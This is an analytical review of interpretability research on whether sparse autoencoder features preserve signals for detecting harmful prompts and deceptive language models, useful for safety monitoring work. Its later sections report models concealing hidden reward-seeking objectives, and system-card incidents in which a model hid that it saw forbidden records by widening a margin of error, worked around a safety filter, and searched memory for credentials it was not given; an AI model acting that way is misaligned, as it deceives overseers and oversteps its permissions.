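They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

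The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The raw activations clearly contained the information needed to detect harmful intent, so the experiment could measure how much of it the SAE kept.

Smith and colleagues trained a second linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. It scored only 0.0018 below the dense probe on prompts like those in training, but 0.048 below on the OOD set. They call the reconstruction probe both "slightly worse" and "significantly worse", and both descriptions are defensible. If the difference is in AUROC, the reconstruction probe misranked only about 5% of OOD pairs, but the dense probe misranked at most about 0.1%.

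The best single feature did much worse and couldn't separate even the training examples. The team also trained k-sparse probes with k from 2 to 50. Probes with five or more features closed most of the gap to the dense probe, although the post's summary gives about 20 as the number needed to fit the training set. Contrary to the team's prediction, even sparse probes that were nearly perfect on familiar prompts did worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones.

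The SAEs might have done badly because they were trained on too few conversations. Google DeepMind had trained its original chat SAEs on the chat model's activations, but the text was pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with no model replies. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned SAEs on real chats. Single features became much better at detecting harmful intent, and the team estimates that fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. This fits the Qwen experiment, in which an SAE trained on chats captured the refusal direction better than one trained on web text.

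Fine-tuning helped the reconstruction probe less. Its OOD shortfall fell by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, while its shortfall on familiar prompts rose slightly, from 0.0018 to 0.0024. The team also trained SAEs on chats from scratch, reset some of the features before fine-tuning, and mixed the probe's own training prompts into the SAE's training data. None of these made a clear difference. Adding the probe's prompts should have helped if the shortfall came from a lack of harmful requests in the SAE's training data, but the results were noisy enough to hide a modest benefit.

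### What a gap between two probes can show

A linear probe on the reconstruction computes a score w·x̂ + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Substituting the decoder's formula for x̂ gives

w·x̂ + b = (W_decᵀ w)·z + (w·b_dec + b)

The right-hand side is the equivalent linear probe on the features, in which feature i has the weight w·d_i.

But some probes on the features have no equivalent on the reconstruction. An SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so different feature activations can produce the same reconstruction. For example, if features 1 and 2 have the same direction, activating either one by the same amount gives the same x̂, so only a probe on z can distinguish the two cases.

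It is less obvious how a probe on the features compares with a dense probe on the raw activation. The SAE encoder is non-linear because it sets most features to zero. One commenter under the Google DeepMind post argued that an SAE probe can learn only some of the functions that a dense probe can, because features are basically linear functions of the activation, but this argument assumes a linear encoder.

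A linear probe can sometimes separate harmful from harmless prompts using SAE features when it can't using raw activations. For example, suppose the activation x is −2 or 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. A linear probe on x has only one threshold, so it can't separate both harmful values from the harmless one. But if the features are max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1), their sum is 1 for both harmful values and 0 for the harmless one, so a linear probe on the features can separate them.

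The features still can't contain information that is absent from the activation x, because the encoder computes them from x alone. If an SAE probe beats a dense linear probe, x already held the information in a form that the linear probe couldn't use. The SAE is useful in that case because it makes the information easier to read. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that, in models that score other models' answers, detectors based on SAE features were far better than dense ones at spotting unstable scores.

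A gap between the dense probe and a k-sparse probe can arise even when the SAE loses nothing. Suppose the average activity of each of 100 features is higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones by half a standard deviation, and the features vary independently with normally distributed noise. A probe that adds up k of them has

AUROC = Φ(0.5 √k / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One feature gives 0.64, five give 0.79, twenty give 0.94 and all 100 give 0.9998. The information is all there, but anyone who looks at only a few features will miss most of it.

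The reconstruction probe is therefore the better test of what the SAE loses. By that test, the SAEs in the Google DeepMind study lost almost none of the information needed to detect harmful intent in familiar prompts. Single features performed poorly mostly because the signal is spread across features.

The OOD shortfall of 0.048 is harder to interpret. The SAE may well discard relevant information, as Smith and colleagues suggest, but the shortfall could also come from what the probes learned from the training prompts. Suppose the activation contains one cue that works on all prompts and another that works only on the training prompts. If the SAE weakens the first cue without removing it, a probe trained on the reconstruction will rely more on the second and do worse on new prompts. A probe trained on more varied prompts might still find the first cue in the reconstruction. Training both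 probes on some of the OOD prompts and testing them on the rest would help separate the two explanations.

### Pooling features over the whole prompt

Classifiers also differ in which tokens they use. Many probes use only the last token of a prompt, though the evidence of harmful intent may be spread across the text. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) reports preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. The researchers worked with a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. For each, they trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using either SAE features or raw activations from the model's middle layer.

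When the SAE classifiers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, they did slightly better than classifiers using raw activations on the synthetic test sets, but slightly worse on the human data set. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this pooling may have made the classifier overfit to synthetic data, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

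SAE features had their clearest advantage on a synthetic test set that the team had translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64. The SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. This is the kind of out-of-distribution advantage that Smith and colleagues had hoped to find. However, the comparison favoured the SAE because the team had trained it on a mix heavily weighted towards biology. Adding biology data to the SAE's training helped on every test set except the human one.

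Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the classifiers trained on features or raw activations. So the same information can be in both the features and the error, and finding it in one doesn't show that the other lacks it. The team tentatively suggests that the sparsity penalty makes features less active than they should be, which leaves part of each one in the error. Where features did worse than raw activations, also giving the classifier the prediction of the error-only classifier closed the gap.

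### A comparison on 113 tasks

Because one data set can favour either method by chance, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Most have little to do with safety, such as recognising front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and Python code, but a few involve toxic messages and hate speech. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

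They asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had other methods. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured its score on test data. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes added to the choices. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features from the least sparse SAEs available, which had worked best in earlier trials.

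With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder conditions in which they thought SAEs might have an advantage:

- **Little data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% of examples in the positive class.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
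- **Changed test data:** eight tasks with altered test prompts, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the conditions tested. When labels were wrong or the test data had changed, the validation data would have been misleading, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. Logistic regression did better on the changed test data.

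Kantamneni and colleagues also tested Anthropic's finding about pooling. Bricken and colleagues had pooled the raw activations the same way as the features, taking the highest value of each coordinate over the prompt. This is a weak baseline, because a single coordinate of an activation usually has no meaning by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained an attention-pooled probe, which learns which tokens to weigh most heavily as well as what to detect in them. On a random subset of the tasks, the choice of baseline greatly affected how often SAE probes beat it.

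| SAE probe reads | Raw-activation probe reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of last token and pooled | Better of last token and attention-pooled | 8.7% |

Much of the apparent benefit of SAEs in the second row came from reading more tokens. The same problem affects *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), which found that SAE features beat raw activations on safety classification. It pooled all the features over the prompt and recorded only whether each was active, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that its baselines used a single token. In their own tests, reducing features to on or off did not help much.

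### Why probes with few features transfer badly

Kantamneni and colleagues traced one out-of-distribution failure to a single feature. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text. The feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when they translated the test prompts into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. People would probably have labelled the feature "living rooms", and the label would have looked right on English text.

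The number of features each probe used may explain why this seems to conflict with Anthropic's result on translated prompts. Anthropic's classifier could use many features, some of which may have represented dangerous biology in any language. The living-room probe depended on one feature tied to English words, so it was only as robust as that feature.

Jailbreaks can cause similar problems, since they wrap a request in new text. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) found that adding irrelevant context to a prompt or changing its format shifted the features more than small edits to wording or punctuation did, in all 27 SAEs they tested. They also measured how each feature's shift affected a safety classifier's score in two models. The 20 features with the most consistent shifts accounted for 43% of the total absolute effect in Gemma 3 4B and 56% in Llama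 3.1 8B. Mei and Ma didn't compare these results with a dense probe's, so the raw activations may be just as sensitive to wrapping.

A good single-feature score isn't strong evidence that the SAE has learned the concept either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose core parts were kept at their random starting values. The best single feature in these SAEs classified concepts about as accurately as the best one in fully trained SAEs. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

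### Harder tests on safety data

The near-perfect score of Google DeepMind's dense probe has not held up on more varied safety data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that dense probes for malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that such probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A decision threshold set on one data set also did not work on another, which AUROC cannot show because it measures only how prompts are ranked.

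*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) contains the most thorough comparison of SAE and dense probes on safety data. Fomin used 18 data sets, merged into 17 for this test, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails). Fomin trained each probe on all but one data set, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every data set.

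Under this method, the dense probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored an AUROC of 0.912, down from 0.996 under ordinary testing, and the SAE probe scored 0.838. The dense probe used layer 31 and the SAE probe used layer 27, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, since a dense probe at layer 27 was slightly more accurate than the one at layer 31. The table shows accuracy on some of the held-out data sets.

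| Held-out data | Type | Dense probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly jailbreaks | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| BIPIA | Mostly prompt injections | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| All 17, weighted by size | | 81.8% | 74.5% |

BIPIA accounts for about 5.3 points of the 7.3-point gap in overall accuracy between the two probes, because it is the largest data set and the probes differ widely on it. The SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 data sets. Neither probe was consistently more accurate on harmful requests and jailbreaks, which most closely match the task in the Google DeepMind study.

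The difference in AUROC also doesn't show that the SAE lost information. Fomin trained a small neural network on the raw activations, and it scored only 0.841, almost the same as the SAE probe, despite having access to everything in them. A more flexible classifier can do worse than a simple one on unfamiliar data, which may also partly explain the SAE probe's lower score.

The dense probe's 42.8% on HarmBench may also help explain why Smith and colleagues scored so high. They trained on HarmBench and took the harmful requests in their OOD test from AdvBench. Fomin's probe did well on AdvBench when HarmBench was in its training data, but when Fomin left both out, accuracy on the two together fell to 44.6%. AdvBench may therefore be an easy test for a probe trained on HarmBench. The comparison is loose, because Smith and colleagues also changed the jailbreaks and measured AUROC instead of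 accuracy.

In other models, the more accurate probe varied. The dense probe was slightly ahead in Llama 3.3 70B, with 83.0% accuracy against 81.2% for the SAE probe at the same layer. In Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe was ahead, with 76.2% against 68.3%. Some of that lead may come from the choice of threshold. The dense probe on Gemma had an AUROC of 0.920, higher than the one on Llama 8B, but it was much less accurate at the standard threshold of 0.5. It seems to have ranked prompts well but needed a different threshold. Fomin doesn't give an AUROC for the SAE probe on Gemma, so we can't tell which probe ranked prompts better.

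Fomin's results also give a real example of the encoder making information easier to read. At layer 27 of Llama 8B, a linear classifier identified which data set a prompt came from 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 86.4% using raw activations. This is a drawback for a safety monitor, because a classifier that recognises the data set can guess the label without detecting any harm.

Two other studies from 2026 detect unsafe prompts from SAE features but don't directly compare them with raw activations. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected about 32 features from a guard model, a model trained to detect unsafe content. Their detector had an average F1 score of 90.8 on three sets of prompts, compared with 84.4 for the guard model itself. (F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe.) A few features can therefore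 make a good detector, at least in a guard model. But Fang and colleagues compared their detector only with other guard models, and a dense probe on the same activations might have done as well or better.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) uses features to flag prompts that look unlike known safe ones, so its detectors need no unsafe examples for training. Across six models, these detectors had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94, while a dense probe trained on unsafe examples scored 0.97 to 0.99. The gap mostly reflects the value of labelled examples, so it is weak evidence about what SAEs lose. The features would be most useful for detecting new kinds of harm for which nobody has collected examples.

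### When a smaller monitor is the main benefit

SAE features may be worth using even if they don't improve accuracy. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built monitors that label each token as a model writes it with one of seven ordinary business topics, such as finance or customer service. They trained three types of small neural network on either raw activations or 150 SAE features per layer, from the last ten layers of Gemma 3 1B and 4B.

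The monitors were about as accurate with SAE features as with raw activations. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B, with SAE features chosen for how much their average activity differs between topics. The score is F1 averaged over the seven topics.

| Type of network | SAE features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Convolutional | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| Transformer | 95.0 | 94.9 |

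The SAE versions had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for the raw versions. Computing the selected features takes another 3.8 million parameters, but the saving is still substantial for the larger networks. The choice of features mattered a lot. When Mallagundla and Patel chose the most active features without using the topic labels, the recurrent network's score on Gemma 3 4B dropped from 96.4 to 87.4.

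These results suggest that 1,500 well-chosen features keep nearly all the information needed to recognise broad topics. Harmful intent is probably harder to detect, since two requests on the same topic can differ only in what the user wants to do. Mallagundla and Patel didn't try other ways of shrinking the raw activations, such as keeping only the directions in which they vary most, so a similar reduction may be possible without an SAE.

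### Finding flaws in the data

Features have been more clearly useful for checking what a classifier has learned. The question-mark feature that Smith and colleagues found in their early data revealed a difference between harmful and harmless examples that was unrelated to harm. They also found and removed other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Without this cleaning, the dense probe would presumably have learned the same false cues and done worse on new prompts, so the final comparison somewhat understates the SAE's contribution.

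Bricken and colleagues used such a cue to attack their own classifiers. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. They wrote three endings in that style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The SAE classifier labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless, and so did the classifier that used raw activations, so the SAE feature had revealed a weakness in both.

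For comparison, they looked for cues in the individual coordinates of the raw activations and found phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!" Adding these phrases had far less effect. But this baseline has the same weakness as before, since single coordinates mean little.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a simple method that works better. When the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, an SAE feature for punctuation did surprisingly well, which led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often in a space. They then ran an ordinary dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The tokens it scored highest were mostly punctuation, which points to the same flaw. An SAE still has the advantage of showing several cues separately, while a dense probe mixes them into one score.

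### Do these results count against SAEs?

Smith and colleagues cited their results and other disappointing findings when they announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give SAE research lower priority. In the comments, Marks added to his objection about sparse probes, arguing that the experiments really test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He thought the negative result showed a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where there was little reason to expect it to help.

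Neel Nanda, replying for the team, said many results had changed his mind, including failures in other applications and known defects in SAEs. He would have been content if SAE probes had performed almost as well as dense probes. A large gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE is bad at learning it.

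Marks's objection doesn't affect the result for the reconstruction probe, which is the study's evidence of signal loss. For Nanda's purpose, it matters little whether the signal is missing or scattered across many features, because someone who inspects a handful of them could overlook it either way.

Another commenter questioned whether the human labels were the right standard. The model may have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but differs in some cases. A feature that captured the model's concept perfectly would then do worse than a dense probe trained on the labels. The commenter suggested testing whether features predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

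Marks proposed a different test, in which people read the features' labels and decide which ones a classifier may use. This would use the main advantage of SAEs, that people can understand their features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks with changed test data, but had a language model judge which features were relevant. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, a small part of what the probes had lost on the new data.

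Fomin tried an automatic version on safety data, removing features whose usefulness depended on a particular data set being in the training mix. By this standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were unreliable in Llama 8B and 44% in Gemma 3 27B. Removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points in Llama and raised accuracy by 0.7 points in Gemma, because the remaining features carried much of the same information. None of these studies had people choose the features for a harmful-intent detector, so Marks's proposal remains largely untested on that task.

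## Do SAE features keep the signals of deception?

In a matched comparison on Gemma 2 27B, probes detected deception about as well from SAE features as from raw activations, though neither worked well on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Features labeled "deception" are less reliable, and in one test most stayed inactive while the model lied. None of these experiments replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, so they don't test whether a model running on the reconstruction would still deceive.

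### Why deception is harder to test than refusal

A judge can usually tell from an answer whether a model refused, but often can't tell whether it lied, because a false statement may be a mistake. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look only for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes. The conversation may contain the truth, for example in the output of a tool the model has just used. The model may answer differently once the researchers remove a pressure to lie. Or its training may have instilled the belief, as when researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal.

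Only the first kind of evidence lets a judge label a lie from the transcript alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. One is lying and the other is telling the truth, but their transcripts have the same structure once the reasoning is removed. A probe on the raw activations told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. The team had trained the probe mostly on lies that a transcript reveals, so it had not simply learned to recognise the two models. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in this setting, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the activations contain no signal.

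Models can also deceive without saying anything false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) studied 1,100 games of Among Us in which language models played impostors trying to avoid discovery. The impostors mostly equivocated and seldom told outright lies. A detector trained on false statements could miss much of this equivocation, and people would often disagree about how to label it.

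Deception signals are also harder to locate than refusal signals. A refusal usually begins in the first few words, so researchers can read the activations just before the answer. A deceptive answer may have one false sentence in the middle of several paragraphs, and averaging over all its tokens can dilute the signal.

Researchers also lack an agreed direction for deception to compare an SAE with, although they have one for refusal. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) shows that a direction for one kind of lie can fit another badly. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on answers in which a model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. In Mistral Small 3.1 24B, the logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at a deeper one. Chance is 0.5, so the probe usually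 rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that these lies are entangled with the model's tendency to refuse. This is plausible because a model that denies having dangerous knowledge sounds much like one that declines to share it. A probe whose score rises with one kind of lie and falls with another doesn't measure deception in general, so its direction would be a poor test of whether an SAE keeps the signals of deception.

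### Comparing probes on features and raw activations

Asking the model a follow-up question gives researchers a fixed place to read the activations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) asked "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No" for the model, and applied a probe there. Moustafa and colleagues describe its reported performance as near-perfect and use the same method to compare dense and SAE probes.

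Moustafa and colleagues took activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers, and encoded them with a Gemma Scope SAE that has 131,072 features. They trained the same types of probe on the features and on the raw activations, then tested them on four sets of lies from the Liars' Bench benchmark. The table gives AUROCs for two of these probes. The transfer probe is a logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples from a separate data set. They trained the same-data probe on half of each test set, using the activations after the follow-up question, and tested it on the other half.

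| What the model lies about | Transfer, raw | Transfer, SAE | Same data, raw | Same data, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

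We can learn little from the transfer scores about what the SAE lost. On two of the four sets, the dense probe did no better than chance, so there was no transfer for the SAE to lose. On the last set, both probes did worse than chance, meaning they tended to rank lies as more honest than the truth. The dense probe transferred only in the first row, where the SAE probe matched it.

The same-data scores are more useful because they show that the activations did contain a signal. The average was 0.77 for both types of input, and the largest gap was 0.03. This SAE therefore kept most of what a linear probe could use to separate these lies from honest answers. But as with harmful intent, the probe may have relied on cues specific to each data set.

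Probes still transferred poorly with the follow-up question. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a follow-up probe on the separate data set, its AUROCs on the four test sets ranged from 0.43 to 0.58 with raw activations and from 0.41 to 0.56 with SAE features.

The AUROCs hardly support their claim that SAE features also helped some probes on the last two sets, where the lies arise under pressure from a harmful context. On the last set, all seven types of probe scored lower with SAE features. The gains were mainly in recall, the share of lies that a probe catches at a fixed threshold, and they were inconsistent. One probe's recall on the last set rose from 20% to 36%, while logistic regression's fell from 32% to 13%. The comparison gives no false-positive rates, so a change in recall may only mean that a probe flagged more or fewer answers, honest and deceptive alike.

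The study covers one layer and one SAE, and has no significance tests. It also leaves unclear whether Gemma 2 27B wrote the lies. Liars' Bench contains lies from several open models, and if Gemma wasn't among them, the probes used Gemma's activations as it processed another model's text. The SAE probes could use all 131,072 features, and the study did not test probes limited to a few features.

### Do features labelled "deception" respond to lies?

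People who inspect a model with an SAE often start by searching the feature labels. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this would reveal a model that is lying to win a game.

Their game is based on Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide their loyalties. The model receives a transcript of five finished rounds and the start of a sixth. It is told that it is the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. The other players then demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models the team tested claimed to be on the other side at least once.

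The prompt's instruction to play ruthlessly to win strongly encouraged the models to lie, and each model had only 2 to 30 trials. These limitations matter less for testing features, because the researchers mainly needed clear examples of lies. The lies are also easy to label, since the model's true role is in the prompt.

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran some of these examples through a Gemma 2 model with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 features. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. They report no comparison with honest answers, so this feature may have been active because the game involves secrecy even when no one lies.

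They then steered more than 100 features in an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties. The model kept claiming to be a snail whether they turned features related to deception down to the minimum or up to the maximum. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the steering tool itself worked.

The main text describes this as a complete failure, but an appendix lists exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lie, but made the model much less coherent. Amplifying a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty admissions. Amplifying one labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly. So some features did affect lying, but their labels didn't reliably indicate which ones.

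These steering results can't show that the SAE lost anything. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), which uses the same steering service, explains that the service adds a scaled version of the feature as the model writes. This implies that the rest of the activation stays in place, in which case a model can keep lying by using other features or the reconstruction error.

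### Wrong labels and missing signals

If a feature labeled "deception" stays inactive when a model lies, the label may be wrong or too broad. Labels usually come from a language model that looks at the texts on which a feature is most active, and those may be news reports or novels about deceit. A feature for stories of betrayal would probably not activate when a model falsely says "I am a Liberal", because that is an ordinary political sentence. The SAE might still represent the lie with features whose labels don't mention deception.

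Alternatively, the SAE may have left the signal in the reconstruction error. Or the activation may contain no deception signal at that token, for example because the model represents the game as fiction and its false claim as part of a role.

Comparing a probe trained on the raw activations with one trained on the reconstruction could help distinguish these explanations, but DeLeeuw and colleagues did not train such probes on their game. Their result is therefore evidence against searching for features by label, but it does not show what the SAE kept.

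DeLeeuw and colleagues examined unlabelled features in a second experiment, where Llama 70B played a stockbroker tempted to trade on inside information. Across its responses to 149 prompts, they compared feature activity between responses in which it made the trade and those in which it refused. The two groups formed visibly different clusters. They take this as a sign that unlabelled features can reveal deception where labelled ones fail.

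But making an illegal trade is different from lying about it, and the experiment sorted responses only by what the model did. In the smaller of the two SAEs, the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades, and quantity fields in structured data. These features seem to represent trading, so the experiment is weak evidence about deception.

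The post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* comes closer to testing concealment. It uses an open copy of a model that Anthropic researchers trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. The data contains 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals this objective and one that admits it. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 43 of about 65,000 features at layer 50 were significantly more active on the concealing answers.

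The inspected features seem to capture style. One was most active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on replies that praise the question before avoiding it. These features are useful clues to evasion, but a search for "deception" would miss them, and many harmless answers contain the same phrases.

The design makes such features likely to appear. The code fed each prewritten answer to the model without the question, so the model was reading an answer that concealed something rather than deciding to conceal anything. The code also averaged the activations over the whole answer before encoding them, although the SAE had learned to encode single-token activations. One of the five features the post lists as significant has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the stated threshold of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷.

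In the ordinary Llama model, the feature for praise showed half as large a difference as in the model trained to conceal (0.020 compared with 0.040), so much of its response came from the text alone. Another feature, which the author did not describe, showed a difference only in the model trained to conceal.

### Finding what a model is hiding

SAE features have helped researchers uncover concealed knowledge, though asking the model in the right way has usually worked better. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. Some models gave hints about a secret word, some followed an instruction written in a simple code called Base64, and some tailored their advice to the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret.

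For the SAE method, the researchers gave the auditor information about the features that scored highest on

score = (average activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1 / how often the feature is active in general)

The second factor lowers the scores of features that are active on almost any text. On ordinary prompts, the selected features improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The control used features from the original model, which did not have the secret. These gave no benefit and sometimes misled the auditor, except in the Base64 setting, where the original model could already decode some of the instructions. The useful signal therefore came mostly from the model's secret knowledge rather than from the words of the conversation.

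Labels were again part of the difficulty. The auditor generally did better with a list of tokens than with written descriptions of features. The secrets were specific words or facts, which are easier to convey with tokens, but the result shows that a description can lose information the SAE has kept.

When the prompt asked for the secret directly, SAEs still helped with the Base64 instructions and the user's gender, but far less than prefilling, which starts the model's answer with words such as "My secret is". Prefilling methods succeeded more than 90% of the time in both settings. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations, in which case an SAE can't recover it.

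The training data can also make such tests too easy. In an earlier version of the study, the secret-word and gender models were trained only on data related to their secrets. This biased their activations towards the secrets and made methods that read the activations unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat data.

The best-known test with human investigators is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the model with the hidden reward-seeking objective. Teams that did not know the objective tried to find it, and three of the four succeeded. Because the teams could use various tools, we can't tell from their success rate how much the SAEs contributed.

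Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured the value of individual tools by replacing the human teams with an AI agent and giving it one extra tool at a time. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The agent had ten guesses at the end of each run. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model, and in 58.0% when it could also use another model to generate many texts for the target to complete. SAEs helped little with any type of target.

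SAEs did help in one case, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when discussing particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active features pointed it towards regulation and criticism of government. Some other tools did better, including two that reached 15 of 16.

In another case, the SAE features contained relevant information, but the agent failed to use it. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

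The SAE tool also read activations from only 50 general prompts. Some of the hidden behaviours appear only in particular situations, so those prompts may never have activated the relevant features. A low success rate in AuditBench is therefore much better evidence of how useful SAEs are to an auditor than of what information they lose.

### Deception features in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used SAE features to study deceptive behaviour in its own models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, was the first to include interpretability tools in its evaluations. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger effort in which researchers used features to search for misbehaviour during training.

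To avoid relying on labels alone, the researchers chose features by comparing pairs of texts that differed in a concept such as deception or unsafe behaviour. They then sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation exceeded the 99th percentile for a reference set. At that threshold, each feature would flag about one ordinary transcript in a hundred, so they had Claude group the flagged transcripts, removed groups in which the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction, and checked the most worrying ones by hand.

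This process found real misbehaviour. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be graded. The model eventually found that information.

The researchers also examined two cover-ups by early versions of the model. In one, the model was instructed not to read certain records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer and widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating activated once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion activated as the model adjusted the margin.

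This change over time is better evidence than a single active feature, because it matches what the model did at each step. But the model also wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a person reading it could have caught the cover-up without an SAE.

In a different incident, a safety filter had blocked a dangerous setting in a script, and the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, even though the text mentioned neither. Another tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model considered the plan legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. A "concealment" feature can therefore be active when a model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

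Steering such features had more complicated effects. In one episode, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it had not been given. When a feature for unsafe and risky code was turned down, the model continued the task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also reduced the search, because the model treated the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common, while a larger one led to refusal.

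Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and the sense that it is bad. If features for lying work similarly, a test at only the minimum and maximum settings, like the one in *The Secret Agenda*, could miss effects in between.

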